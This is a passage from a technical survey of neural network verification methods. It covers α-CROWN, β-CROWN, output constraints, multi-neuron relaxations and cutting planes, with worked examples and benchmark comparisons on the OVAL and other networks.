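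A second benchmark used two larger networks, with 16,643 and 49,411 neurons. BaBSR with Gurobi timed out on 26% and 36% of their properties. Replacing Gurobi with the proximal solver lowered these rates to 22% and 34%, while BaDNB lowered them to 5% and 14%. On these networks, better splits and faster computation of intermediate bounds reduced timeouts more than the new solver for the final bound did.

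### Scores for properties of two inputs

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a verifier that extends BaBSR's scores to properties that compare two inputs. The paper considers global robustness, which requires that, for any two inputs in a region that differ by at most ε, a chosen output differs by at most δ. SABRE analyses two copies of the network together and tracks the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons.

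SABRE splits on the sign of such a difference. If the pre-activation in one copy is larger than in the other by Δz ≥ 0, then the ReLU outputs differ by between 0 and Δz. This range is much narrower than the one the relaxation allows when the sign is unknown. To choose a pair, SABRE takes the dual of a linear program that covers both copies and the differences. As in BaBSR, a backward pass gives each neuron's contribution to the bound, and the score estimates how a split would change the bound. SABRE computes the actual bounds by solving linear programs. It is incomplete, because the individual ReLUs may remain unstable even when the signs of all the differences are known.

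Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems. RaVeN, the method that computes the initial relaxation, solved 115 of them without splitting, and SABRE solved another 204. The table shows how many of those 204 each splitting method solved.

| Networks | SABRE | Individual neurons, scores from the same dual |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 67 | 9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 54 | 27 |
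| MNIST, convolutional | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 33 | 23 |

CIFAR-10 was the exception, and the result there depended on ε. Splitting individual neurons solved 16 problems to SABRE's 5 at ε = 1/256, but 4 to SABRE's 8 at 3/256. When the inputs are very close, the differences already have narrow bounds, so fixing their signs helps little. Fukuda and colleagues also found many more unstable ReLUs in the CIFAR-10 network than in the other convolutional networks.

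When SABRE chose its pairs at random rather than by score, it solved 44 of the ACAS Xu problems instead of 67, and 11 problems instead of 27 for the convolutional MNIST network.

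## 2020 to 2026: bound propagation with optimised slopes and multipliers

The dual solvers of 2020 and 2021 beat bound propagation inside branch and bound, but only propagation with fixed slopes. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) optimised the slopes instead. This gave the linear program's dual bound without a separate dual solver, except after a split, because slopes alone cannot express the constraint on the split neuron's sign. Later work added multipliers for these constraints, and then for constraints on the network's output.

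### Gradient steps on the slopes

The backward pass consists of matrix products and a choice of line for each neuron, so deep-learning software can compute the gradient of the final bound with respect to the slopes. Xu and colleagues treat the slope of every unstable neuron as a parameter, α, and improve the bound by projected gradient steps. Each step moves the slopes along the gradient, then sets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. Later papers call this method α-CROWN.

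In the running example, lower slopes s1 and s2 for the first two neurons give

f ≥ s1x + s2(1 - 2x) - ½(1 - x) = (s1 - 2s2 + ½)x + s2 - ½.

The minimum over x in [-1, 1] is s2 - ½ - |s1 - 2s2 + ½|. CROWN sets both slopes to 1, which gives a minimum of 0 at x = 1. Increasing a slope raises the lower line where the pre-activation is positive and lowers it where the pre-activation is negative. At x = 1 the first two pre-activations are 1 and -1, so the gradient is (1, -1). A step of size 1/4 gives slopes of 5/4 and 3/4, and the projection resets the first to 1. The new bound is 0.25, which is the LP optimum.

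Each slope s can be written in terms of Wong and Kolter's multipliers as s = τ/(μ + τ), where μ is the multiplier on y ≥ 0 and τ is the multiplier on y ≥ z. Optimising the slopes therefore optimises over the dual of the linear program, and for fixed intermediate bounds and no splits, the best slopes give exactly the single-neuron LP bound.

After the change of variables, the bound need not be a concave function of the slopes, because the slopes of successive layers in a deep network multiply each other. Gradient steps may therefore not reach the best slopes. Xu and colleagues nevertheless obtained good bounds quickly, with 100 steps before the first split and 10 for each later subproblem.

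De Palma and colleagues' tests had not shown whether propagation did badly in branch and bound because of its fixed slopes. Xu and colleagues answered this question with experiments on the same three CIFAR-10 architectures, using BaBSR's rule for choosing splits. The table gives average seconds per property on two of the networks, with a limit of one hour.

| Bounding method | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|
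| Linear programming solver | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Fixed slopes, subproblems in batches on a GPU | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Optimised slopes, one subproblem at a time | 737 | 287 |
| Optimised slopes, in batches | 375 | 82 |

With fixed slopes, the verifier was slightly slower than the linear programming solver even with large batches. Optimising the slopes made it several times faster, even without batching. The proximal solver for Lagrangian decomposition, with the same splitting rule, averaged 511 seconds on the Wide network and 230 on the Deep one. On the hardest properties of the smaller Base network, the verifier with optimised slopes took 634 seconds and the proximal solver took 628.

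Adjustable slopes have since become a common starting point. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) use them in the verifier Marabou for most neurons and reserve more computationally intensive bounds for a selected few.

### Optimising the intermediate bounds

Optimised propagation can also give a tighter bound than a linear program. This is consistent with the barrier theorem, which compares the two methods for the same intermediate bounds. A linear program treats each neuron's intermediate bounds l and u as constants, because the upper side of the triangle has slope u/(u - l) and the constraints would be nonlinear if l and u were variables. Propagation computes l and u with backward passes, so they depend on the slopes used in earlier layers. A gradient step can therefore raise the final bound both by choosing better lower lines and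 by narrowing the triangles.

Suppose a second hidden layer is added to the running example. Its two neurons receive f and f + 1, and the new margin is relu(f + 1) - relu(f). Since f is never below 0.5, this margin equals 1 for every input. Fast-Lin's slopes bound f between -0.25 and 2.5, so the neuron that receives f is unstable. In a linear program built on these bounds, that neuron's output can be as high as (10/11)(f + 1/4), and the program's lower bound on the margin is 35/44, or about 0.80. The best slopes raise the lower bound on f to 0.25. Both neurons are then stable, their outputs are f and f + 1, and a single backward pass gives the exact margin of 1.

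In an illustration by Xu and colleagues, a linear program built on unoptimised limits gave a much tighter bound than propagation with unoptimised slopes. Optimised propagation soon gave a tighter bound than that linear program. A second linear program, built on the optimised limits, gave a slightly tighter bound still.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, measured how much the intermediate bounds matter on seven adversarially trained networks. They counted how many of 200 images each method certified, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for three of the networks.

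| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10, smaller network | CIFAR-10, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, fixed slopes | 1.0% | 23.5% | 21.5% |
| LP on Wong and Kolter's intermediate bounds | 0.5% | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| LP on CROWN's intermediate bounds | 3.5% | 24.0% | 21.5% |
| Optimised slopes, including for intermediate bounds | 14.0% | 25.0% | 21.5% |
| LP on the optimised intermediate bounds | 14.0% | 25.0% | 21.5% |
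| Upper limit from an attack | 76.5% | 53.0% | 65.0% |

The linear program on Wong and Kolter's intermediate bounds certified fewer images than plain CROWN, although it solved its last step exactly. On all seven networks, optimised slopes certified as many images as a linear program on the same intermediate bounds. They were also much faster, taking 5.5 seconds per image instead of 977 on the larger CIFAR-10 network. Better intermediate bounds made a large difference only on the MNIST network, and even there most of the gap between the number of images certified and the upper bound from the attack remained.

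### The limit of better intermediate bounds

However well a verifier optimises the slopes, it cannot beat LP-ALL, the method in which Salman and colleagues computed every intermediate bound by linear programming. This can be inferred from their theorem by induction on the layers. Compare the limits that the two methods give each neuron:

1. In the first hidden layer, pre-activations are linear functions of the input, and both methods find the exact limits.
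2. Suppose that in every layer before layer k, LP-ALL's interval for each neuron lies inside the propagated interval. The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph over the interval, so the triangle of the narrower interval lies inside the triangle of the wider one.
3. The linear program for a neuron in layer k therefore minimises over a smaller set with LP-ALL's triangles than with the propagated ones, and its optimum is at least as high.
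4. By the theorem, the propagated lower limit cannot exceed the optimum over the larger set. LP-ALL's lower limit is therefore at least as high as the propagated one. The same argument applied to -z covers the upper limit, so the nesting holds in layer k too.

The margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer, like one more pre-activation, so its propagated bound cannot exceed LP-ALL's bound either.

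The argument assumes that the verifier bounds each neuron using only the layers before it. It also assumes that both methods use the same constraints, which is not true after a split if propagation optimises only the slopes.

### What slopes miss after a split

After splitting on a neuron, the verifier can set the neuron's upper bound u to 0 in one case and its lower bound l to 0 in the other. But propagation still minimises its final function over the whole input region, including inputs that give the neuron the wrong sign for that case.

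Xu and colleagues showed that branch and bound may never finish if propagation ignores the constraints that splits place on the input. Their example network has one input x in [-1, 1], two neurons that both receive x, and the margin relu(x) - relu(x), which is always zero. The goal is to prove that the margin is at least zero. Splitting both neurons gives four cases. If both are on or both are off, propagation finds the correct bound of 0. If the first is off and the second is on, the margin becomes -x, and propagation gives a bound of -1 because it minimises over the whole interval. The reverse case gives x and also -1. The only input in either mixed case is x = 0, where the margin is 0, but propagation does not detect this, and no neuron remains to split.

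The verifier restored completeness with a linear programming solver, which takes the signs of all split neurons into account. For completeness, the solver only needs to check the cases in which every unstable neuron has a fixed sign. Because the solver is slow, the verifier called it only when the list of unresolved subproblems had reached 12,000.

The running example shows that the omission also loosens bounds long before the last split. Split the first neuron and take the case z1 ≤ 0, which means x ≤ 0. The first output is then zero. If the verifier keeps the original input range and the other neurons' intermediate bounds, the propagated function is

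s2(1 - 2x) - ½(1 - x) = (½ - 2s2)x + s2 - ½.

The best slope is s2 = 1/4, which gives a bound of only -0.25, compared with 0.25 from the best slopes without the split. A larger s2 would raise the function for every x ≤ 0, but it would lower the value at x = 1, which is -s2. This value still limits the bound, even though x = 1 is outside the case.

### One multiplier for each split neuron

Wang and colleagues fixed this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split neuron. In the case z ≤ 0, the verifier adds βz to the margin. This term is at most zero, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the margin. In the case z ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βz for the same reason.

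In the example, adding βx changes the propagated function to

(½ - 2s2 + β)x + s2 - ½.

With s2 = 1 and β = 1.5, the coefficient on x is zero and the bound is 0.5, which is the optimum of the linear program for this case. The slope s2 = 1 is exact for x ≤ 0, where the second neuron is always on. Without β, that slope would give a bound of -1, because the function would fall steeply towards x = 1.

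The multiplier changes only one step of the backward pass. If a neuron's output has coefficient a, the coefficient on its pre-activation z becomes β instead of 0 after a split to z ≤ 0, and a - β instead of a after a split to z ≥ 0. The pass still takes the same order of computation, and setting β = 0 gives the ordinary propagated bound. A verifier can optimise slopes and multipliers together by gradient steps, and the bound is valid for every slope between 0 and 1 and every β ≥ 0. Wang and colleagues used 20 steps of Adam.

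Their Corollary 3.2.1 states that, for fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes and multipliers give exactly the optimum of the linear program with the split constraints. The proof has two directions:

- An LP solver's optimal multipliers can be turned into slopes by s = τ/(μ + τ), and its multipliers on the split constraints serve as β. The backward pass then computes the same dual value, so the best propagated bound is at least the LP's dual optimum.
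- Any slopes and β can be turned back into admissible multipliers for the linear program, with the same value. The best propagated bound therefore cannot exceed the dual optimum.

The dual optimum then equals the LP optimum by strong duality. In this setting, bound propagation and the dual method solve the same optimisation problem in different variables. Lagrangian decomposition has the same optimum, so it can differ from them only in how quickly it approaches that optimum.

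The multipliers also resolve the mixed cases in Xu and colleagues' network. When the first neuron is off and the second is on, the margin is -x. Setting β = 1 for the first neuron adds x, which gives a bound of 0. In the reverse case the margin is x, and subtracting x also gives a bound of 0.

If a case contains no inputs, the dual has no finite maximum and the bound can keep rising. The verifier can discard the case once the bound is positive. When all unstable neurons have fixed signs, no relaxation remains and the bound is concave in β, so a careful ascent finds the optimum. Branch and bound with β-CROWN is therefore complete without an LP solver. Wang and colleagues note that in practice the verifier usually finishes or runs out of time before splitting every unstable neuron.

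### β-CROWN and BaDNB on the OVAL networks

Wang and colleagues ran their verifier on the 300 OVAL properties that De Palma and colleagues had used, with the same one-hour limit. They tested it with two splitting rules, BaBSR's and filtered smart branching (FSB), which BaDNB uses. Each entry below gives the average time and the share of properties that timed out.

| Bounding method and splitting rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
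|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition, proximal solver, BaBSR | 808 s, 20% | 506 s, 10% | 266 s, 4% |
| Optimised slopes only, BaBSR | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6.1 s, 0% |
| BaDNB (proximal solver, FSB) | 309 s, 7% | 166 s, 4% | 10.5 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |

With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN had three timeouts on the Base network, compared with BaDNB's seven, and half as many as BaDNB on the Wide network. Timeouts account for most of the average time on these networks. If each counts as a full hour, those on the Base network contribute 252 seconds to BaDNB's average of 309 and 108 seconds to β-CROWN's average of 118.

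Both methods approach the same LP bound, so the difference came from speed. On the Base network, BaDNB examined 38,239 subproblems on average and β-CROWN examined 208,018, with β-CROWN examining about 14 times as many per second. Wang and colleagues say decomposition is slower partly because it typically needs hundreds of iterations to reach a bound close to the LP's.

BaDNB's times came from its developers, so the hardware may have differed. A test without a GPU suggests that hardware was not the main reason for β-CROWN's advantage on the Base network. On a single processor core, β-CROWN averaged 249 seconds on that network with 4% timeouts, still better than BaDNB on its GPU. On the other two networks, single-core β-CROWN was slower than BaDNB, averaging 178 and 47 seconds.

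In a further test on the Wide network, the verifier took 149 seconds on average when it optimised only the slopes, 89 when it optimised only the multipliers, and 78 when it optimised both. The joint optimisation of intermediate bounds contributed less. Removing it increased the time from 78 to 91 seconds on the Wide network and reduced it from 5.7 to 5.2 seconds on the easy Deep network.

β-CROWN optimises intermediate bounds only before the first split, which limits how much they can contribute. Giving each neuron's bounds their own slopes and multipliers would require on the order of L²d² variables for L layers of d neurons, so Wang and colleagues let all neurons in a layer share them. Even so, recomputing the intermediate bounds for every subproblem took too long to be worthwhile on most networks, so after a split the verifier updates only the bounds of the split neuron.

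Branch and bound also closed much of the gap that the linear programs had left. On the three networks in the earlier table of certified images, β-CROWN with FSB certified 70.5%, 41.5% and 46.5% of images, taking an average of 21, 50 and 32 seconds per image. Each bound still cannot exceed the LP limit, but splitting removes relaxations, which raises the limit until it is high enough to certify the image.

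### Constraints from the output

To prove that the margin f(x) is positive, a verifier only has to rule out inputs with f(x) ≤ 0. It can therefore add f(x) ≤ 0 as a constraint and use it to tighten the bounds on the input and on every hidden neuron. If this constraint leads to a contradiction, the property holds.

Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, give such constraints multipliers in their method INVPROP. Their basic problem is to minimise a linear function cᵀx over the inputs whose outputs satisfy Hf(x) + d ≤ 0, where f may have several outputs. For any multipliers γ ≥ 0, the minimum of

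cᵀx + γᵀ(Hf(x) + d)

over the whole input region is a valid lower bound. This expression is the output of a slightly larger network, in which a direct connection carries cᵀx past the hidden layers. An ordinary backward pass can bound it from below, and gradient steps can optimise γ together with the slopes. To bound a hidden neuron, the direct connection starts at that neuron's layer.

In the running example, Fast-Lin's slopes gave f ≥ ¼ - ½x. With c = 1 and γ = 2, the expression is at least x + 2(¼ - ½x) = ½. Any input with a margin of zero or less must therefore satisfy x ≥ ½. For x between ½ and 1, all three neurons are stable and the margin is x, which is positive, so no such input exists. This proves the property, even though the propagated bound over the whole range was -¼.

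With output constraints, a verifier can also prove more than the single-neuron LP can. Suppose we want to show that the margin always exceeds 0.4, but the LP bound is only 0.25. The verifier assumes f ≤ 0.4, discards the inputs that the propagated function rules out, and recomputes the intermediate bounds and Fast-Lin's slopes on the remaining range.

| Input range | Propagated function | Minimum | Inputs that remain |
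|---|---|---|---|
| [-1, 1] | 1/4 - x/2 | -0.25 | x ≥ -0.3 |
| [-0.3, 1] | 5/13 - 3x/13 | 0.154 | x ≥ -0.067 |
| [-0.067, 1] | 15/32 - x/16 | 0.406 | none |

The third round completes the proof without a split. LP-ALL could not have done this, since it also gives 0.25. The induction on nested triangles no longer applies, because the bounds on the hidden neurons now depend on a later layer.

One pass from the first layer to the last is not enough. Kotha and colleagues start from quickly computed bounds, then go through all the layers repeatedly, tightening the bounds on each neuron using the latest bounds on all the others. On a control problem, repeating the passes narrowed the bounds in one layer by two orders of magnitude and reduced the ratio of the computed input region's volume to the true one by four orders of magnitude.

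The control problem is to find which states of a simple moving system will lead into an obstacle when a neural network steers. The input is initially constrained only to a wide range of states, so bounds derived from it alone are almost useless. INVPROP's bounds were more than 2,500 times tighter than the previous best and were computed 2.5 times faster. For a simulated quadrotor with a six-dimensional state, they were 257 times tighter. In both problems the output constraint provides most of the information, so these figures are little evidence of how much INVPROP improves robustness certificates. In robustness tests, Kotha and colleagues report that by using output constraints they verified more properties than the previous best tools on several benchmarks, including one with a network of 167,000 neurons.

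### Shrinking the domain with one multiplier

INVPROP optimises slopes and multipliers for every hidden neuron, which would take too long to repeat after each split. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reuses the linear functions that earlier backward passes produced. If gᵀx + h is a propagated lower bound on the margin, any remaining counterexample must satisfy gᵀx + h ≤ 0. A split to z ≤ 0 gives a constraint of the same form from the lower bound on z, and a split to z ≥ 0 gives one from the upper bound.

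Their more precise method, complete clipping, improves a hidden neuron's lower limit by minimising its propagated function aᵀx + c over the input box subject to one such constraint. With centre x̂ and half-widths ε_j, the dual function is

D(β) = (a + βg)ᵀx̂ - Σ_j |a_j + βg_j|ε_j + c + βh, for β ≥ 0.

This is a concave, piecewise linear function of the scalar β, with breakpoints where some a_j + βg_j is zero. The algorithm sorts the breakpoints and finds the one where the function stops rising. This gives the exact optimum of a linear program with n variables in O(n log n) operations. In the running example, minimising x subject to ¼ - ½x ≤ 0 gives D(β) = ¼β - |1 - ½β|. Its maximum is 0.5 at β = 2, the same bound and multiplier as before.

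With several constraints, the algorithm adjusts one multiplier at a time and keeps the others fixed. One pass may fall short of the optimum, and its result depends on the order of the constraints, but the bound is always valid. Zhou and colleagues compared this GPU procedure with Gurobi, which they stopped after ten iterations of its dual simplex method. Their procedure took 0.0028 seconds per round with a mean error of 0.00085, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds with a mean error of 0.0007.

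Solving a problem for each neuron is still slow when there are many unstable neurons and subproblems. Relaxed clipping instead shrinks the input box once, as in the running example. For each coordinate, it sets all the others to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solves for the furthest value the coordinate can still take. For one constraint, this gives the smallest box that contains all the remaining inputs. The verifier then evaluates the stored linear functions of all hidden neurons on the new box, without a new backward pass. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while propagating the bounds again could take 10 seconds.

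Clipping makes it practical to tighten intermediate bounds during branch and bound, which β-CROWN could do in principle but only with too much computation. Zhou and colleagues report up to 96% fewer subproblems on some of their benchmarks.

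## 2020 to 2026: constraints over several neurons

A verifier can exceed the single-neuron LP bound without splitting by adding constraints that link several neurons. One such constraint is enough in the running example. For every x, relu(x) - relu(-x) = x, so the outputs of the first and third neurons satisfy y1 - y3 = x. The linear program's minimising point, x = 0.5, y1 = 0.5 and y3 = 0.25, violates this equation.

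Only one direction of the equation is needed, x - y1 + y3 ≤ 0. Adding this expression to the margin with a multiplier β ≥ 0 gives

(1 - β)y1 + y2 - (1 - β)y3 + βx.

For β between 0 and 1, lower slopes of 1 and ¾ - ¼β for the first two neurons cancel the coefficient on x and give a bound of ¼ + ¼β. The bound rises from ¼ without the constraint (β = 0) to ½ at β = 1, where only y2 + x remains. Since ½ is the true minimum, no split is needed.

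The separate triangles do not capture the connection between the two neurons. At x = 0 both neurons output zero, but each triangle independently allows any output up to 0.5. The points (x, y1, y3) that the network can produce form two line segments, and their convex hull is a flat triangle in the plane y1 - y3 = x. The separate triangles allow a solid region around it. No multipliers on the old constraints can remove the points outside the flat triangle, so the improvement comes from the added constraint, and its multiplier only brings that constraint into the bound.

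This constraint was easy to find by hand. In a large network, a verifier needs a systematic way to find useful constraints and a fast way to compute bounds with them.

### One neuron together with its inputs

In 2020, Ross Anderson and colleagues published a relaxation that still treats one neuron at a time but includes the linear map from the neuron's inputs to its pre-activation z. The triangle relaxation relates the neuron's output only to z. Many inputs give the same z, and for some of them the triangle allows outputs that are much too high.

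For a neuron y = relu(p + q) with p and q both in [-1, 1], the pre-activation lies in [-2, 2], so the upper bound of the triangle relaxation is y ≤ 1 + (p + q)/2. At p = 1 and q = -1, this allows an output of 1, although the true output is 0. The convex hull of all points (p, q, y) has two upper bounds instead, y ≤ 1 + p and y ≤ 1 + q, whose average is the triangle's bound. At the same point, y ≤ 1 + q allows only an output of 0.

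For a neuron with inputs xᵢ, weights wᵢ and constant b, there is one inequality for every subset S of the inputs:

y ≤ Σ_{i in S} wᵢ(xᵢ - Lᵢ(1 - δ)) + δ(b + Σ_{i not in S} wᵢUᵢ).

The variable δ is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on, and the relaxation allows any value in between. Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the ends of xᵢ's range that make wᵢxᵢ smallest and largest, respectively. When δ = 1, the right side is the pre-activation with some of its terms replaced by their largest values, so it is at least y. When δ = 0, the output is zero and every term on the right is at least zero.

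The empty and full subsets give the two upper limits of the ordinary mixed-integer formulation, with interval limits for l and u. A neuron with n inputs therefore has 2ⁿ - 2 new inequalities, too many to write down, but finding the most violated one at a given point takes only one pass over the inputs. Each input contributes either wᵢ(xᵢ - Lᵢ(1 - δ)) or δwᵢUᵢ to the right side, so taking the smaller term for every input gives the most violated inequality. At p = 1, q = -1 and δ = ½, the choices are 1.5 or 0.5 for p and -0.5 or 0.5 for q. The smaller values sum to 0, which rules out the triangle's output of 1.

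A linear programming solver can use this search in rounds. It solves the program with the triangles, adds the inequalities that the solution violates most, and solves the program again. Christian Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derived an equivalent version without δ. According to *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021), this version has half as many variables but more constraints, by a factor that grows linearly.

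In the running example, the new inequalities leave the bound at 0.25, because each neuron has a single input and the only subsets of its inputs are the empty and full ones. The relaxation captures how the inputs of one neuron combine, but it contains no constraint that links two neurons of the same layer.

The original formulation could be looser than the triangle relaxation, because it computes each neuron's limits from the ranges of its inputs and ignores any tighter intermediate bounds. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2024) therefore keeps the triangle constraints, with their intermediate bounds, alongside the new ones.

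### A dual with exponentially many multipliers

Each inequality in this relaxation has its own multiplier in the dual, so there are exponentially many multipliers too. The solver can leave out any multiplier that is zero, because it has no effect. Active Set, the 2021 method, starts with multipliers only for the layer equations and the ordinary constraints. The limits on the individual variables are the only constraints left out of the Lagrangian, so the solver sets each output and each δ to whichever end of its range lowers the objective.

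After a fixed number of supergradient steps, Active Set searches for violated inequalities at the current minimising point and adds one new multiplier for each neuron. Each new multiplier starts at zero, which leaves the bound unchanged, and later steps can raise the bound. De Palma and colleagues prove that the search finds the multipliers with the largest supergradient entries, which makes them a sensible choice for quick improvement. Active Set adds them before the current multipliers have converged. Waiting for convergence would not guarantee a better choice, because even at the best multipliers, the point that minimises the Lagrangian need not solve the linear program.

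The set of multipliers grows with each addition, so available memory limits how tight the bound can become. In 2024, De Palma and colleagues added a second solver, Saddle Point, which restricts the range of the multipliers and uses Frank-Wolfe-type steps. These steps change few multipliers at a time, so memory grows only linearly with the size of the network. However, the restricted range may exclude the best multipliers.

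By weak duality, neither solver's bound can exceed the optimum of the Anderson relaxation. The added inequalities raise that optimum, and the dual makes it practical to approach it on a GPU. De Palma and colleagues report better bounds than Gurobi in about a tenth of its time. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller speedup for Active Set over a linear program with one added inequality per neuron. Active Set took 16.9 seconds on an MNIST network, compared with 52.4 for the linear program, and 10.2 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 21.3. The older solver for Lagrangian decomposition took only 2.5 and 1.5 seconds on these networks, but it solves the looser relaxation.

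The extra time was worthwhile inside branch and bound. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, collected published results on the OVAL properties. On the Base network, with BaBSR used to choose the splits, replacing Lagrangian decomposition with Active Set reduced the average number of subproblems from 195,480 to 12,005, the average time from 808 to 382 seconds, and timeouts from 20% to 7%. On the Deep network, where Lagrangian decomposition already had few timeouts, the average time fell only from 266 to 190 seconds.

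β-CROWN, with the same splitting rule, was soon faster on both networks even though it used only the triangles.

### Groups of neurons in one layer

kPoly, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, relaxes small groups of k neurons in the same layer together. For each combination of signs, the outputs of the group are linear in its pre-activations. The convex hull of all these cases gives inequalities that hold for the whole group.

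In the running example, the first and third neurons have pre-activations x and -x. If x ≥ 0, their outputs are x and 0, and if x ≤ 0, they are 0 and -x. Both cases satisfy y1 - y3 = x, so the hull satisfies it too. The verifier has to establish that the pre-activations are opposite, which it can do by bounding their sum with ordinary propagation.

The number of sign combinations doubles with each added neuron, so computing exact hulls is practical only for small groups. PRIMA, which Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues published in 2022, approximates the hulls so that it can handle more groups. Both methods pass the added constraints to a linear programming solver to tighten the bound.

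Shmuel and Katz tested whether a few groups would be enough. Their partial multi-neuron relaxation scores neurons with a rule adapted from branching and picks two or three unstable ones from the layer with the highest total score. It then forms inequalities of the form

Σₖ εₖ(yₖ - rₖzₖ) ≤ d,

where rₖ is the slope of one of the neuron's lines and each εₖ is -1, 0 or 1, with at least two of them nonzero. This gives four inequalities for two neurons and 20 for three, for each choice of lines. The main computation is to find the smallest valid constant d.

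With the slopes of the upper lines, both ½, and ε = (-1, 1), the left side for the first and third neurons of the running example is

-(y1 - ½x) + (y3 + ½x) = x - y1 + y3.

This is the expression that gave the exact bound. Its largest value over the two triangles is 0.5, so setting d = 0.5 gives an inequality that the triangles already imply. If the verifier instead enforces each of the four combinations of the neurons' signs in turn, the largest value is 0 every time, so d = 0. Shmuel and Katz likewise optimise d for each combination of signs, using a generalised version of INVPROP's dual, and keep the weakest result. The dual tightens d, but the new information about the group comes from treating the neurons' cases separately.

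Linear programs then use the new inequalities to narrow the bounds on individual neurons. Shmuel and Katz did this once, at the start of each run of the verifier Marabou, which otherwise uses DeepPoly. They ran 344 robustness queries on small MNIST networks, with a time limit of just under four hours per query.

| Network | Queries | DeepPoly only | A few selected neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
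| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| All six networks | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

Generating constraints for nearly all neurons usually took too long to be useful. On the network with bilinear and softmax layers, however, the full set solved all 36 queries in an average of 6,485 seconds, while the partial method solved 29 in an average of 54 seconds. On easy queries, plain DeepPoly was often faster than either method. The tests show that a few joint constraints help Marabou, but they did not include faster verifiers such as PRIMA, kPoly or β-CROWN.

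### Cutting planes in the backward pass

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that holds for the real network and removes part of the relaxed region. Zhang and colleagues extended bound propagation to arbitrary cuts in a method called GCP-CROWN. A cut may involve the pre-activations z, the outputs y and the variables δ of neurons in any layer:

hᵀz + gᵀy + qᵀδ ≤ d.

Each cut has a multiplier β ≥ 0. The backward pass adds βg to the coefficients on the outputs and βh to those on the pre-activations, and subtracts βd from the constant. In the running example, the cut x - y1 + y3 ≤ 0 has coefficient 1 on z1, -1 on y1 and 1 on y3. With β = 1, the pass computes the bound of 0.5 found earlier. A split multiplier is the special case in which the cut involves only a single pre-activation.

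Terms in δ need an extra rule, because ordinary propagation has no such variable. Suppose a neuron's output has a negative coefficient a, and the cuts together put a coefficient v on its δ. The pass then replaces the usual slope of the upper line, u/(u - l), by

(u - v/|a|)/(u - l),

limited to values between 0 and 1. With v = 0 this is the ordinary upper line. Gradient steps then optimise β together with the lower slopes, as in β-CROWN.

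Zhang and colleagues obtained the cuts from a mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver. Such solvers generate many cuts before they start branching, and can often prove a property with little branching afterwards. The verifier runs the solver CPLEX on the CPU with branching switched off, and collects new cuts as they appear while branch and bound runs on the GPU. All the cuts come from the original problem, so they are valid in every subproblem. The verifier handles the easiest subproblems first, so that stronger cuts are ready when it reaches the hard ones.

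The table shows average times and timeouts on the OVAL properties, with a limit of one hour.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep | Average subproblems, Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN, no cuts | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% | 208,018 |
| MIP solver with optimised intermediate bounds | 336 s, 3% | 204 s, 0% | 77 s, 0% | 8,523 |
| GCP-CROWN with MIP cuts | 4.1 s, 0% | 3.0 s, 0% | 3.9 s, 0% | 2,581 |

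β-CROWN bounds subproblems quickly but needs a great many. The MIP solver needs few but bounds them slowly. The combination solved every property, usually within seconds. Much of the improvement in average time over β-CROWN comes from avoiding its few timeouts. GCP-CROWN without cuts is the same program as β-CROWN, so the gain must come from the added constraints and the changes in search order made to exploit them. The dual form makes the constraints cheap enough to use in thousands of subproblems.

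On the harder OVAL set from 2021, attacks disproved all but 27 properties. The earlier verifier based on β-CROWN proved 11 of these, and GCP-CROWN proved about twice as many. MN-BaB, which combines branch and bound with joint constraints within single layers, proved 10. GCP-CROWN's advantage suggests that cuts across several layers help, although the programs also differ in other ways.

### Cuts from finished branches

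A MIP solver may produce no cuts before the time limit when the network is large. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, derived cuts from branch and bound itself. Their method, BICCOS, uses the subproblems that the verifier has already proved. If the property holds whenever certain neurons have certain signs, a counterexample cannot have that combination of signs, and a cut can exclude it everywhere else. For neurons that are on in the proved case (the set P) and off (the set N), the cut is

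Σ_{i in P} δᵢ - Σ_{i in N} δᵢ ≤ |P| - 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. Such a cut may remove real behaviour of the network, but only behaviour that the verifier has already shown to be safe.

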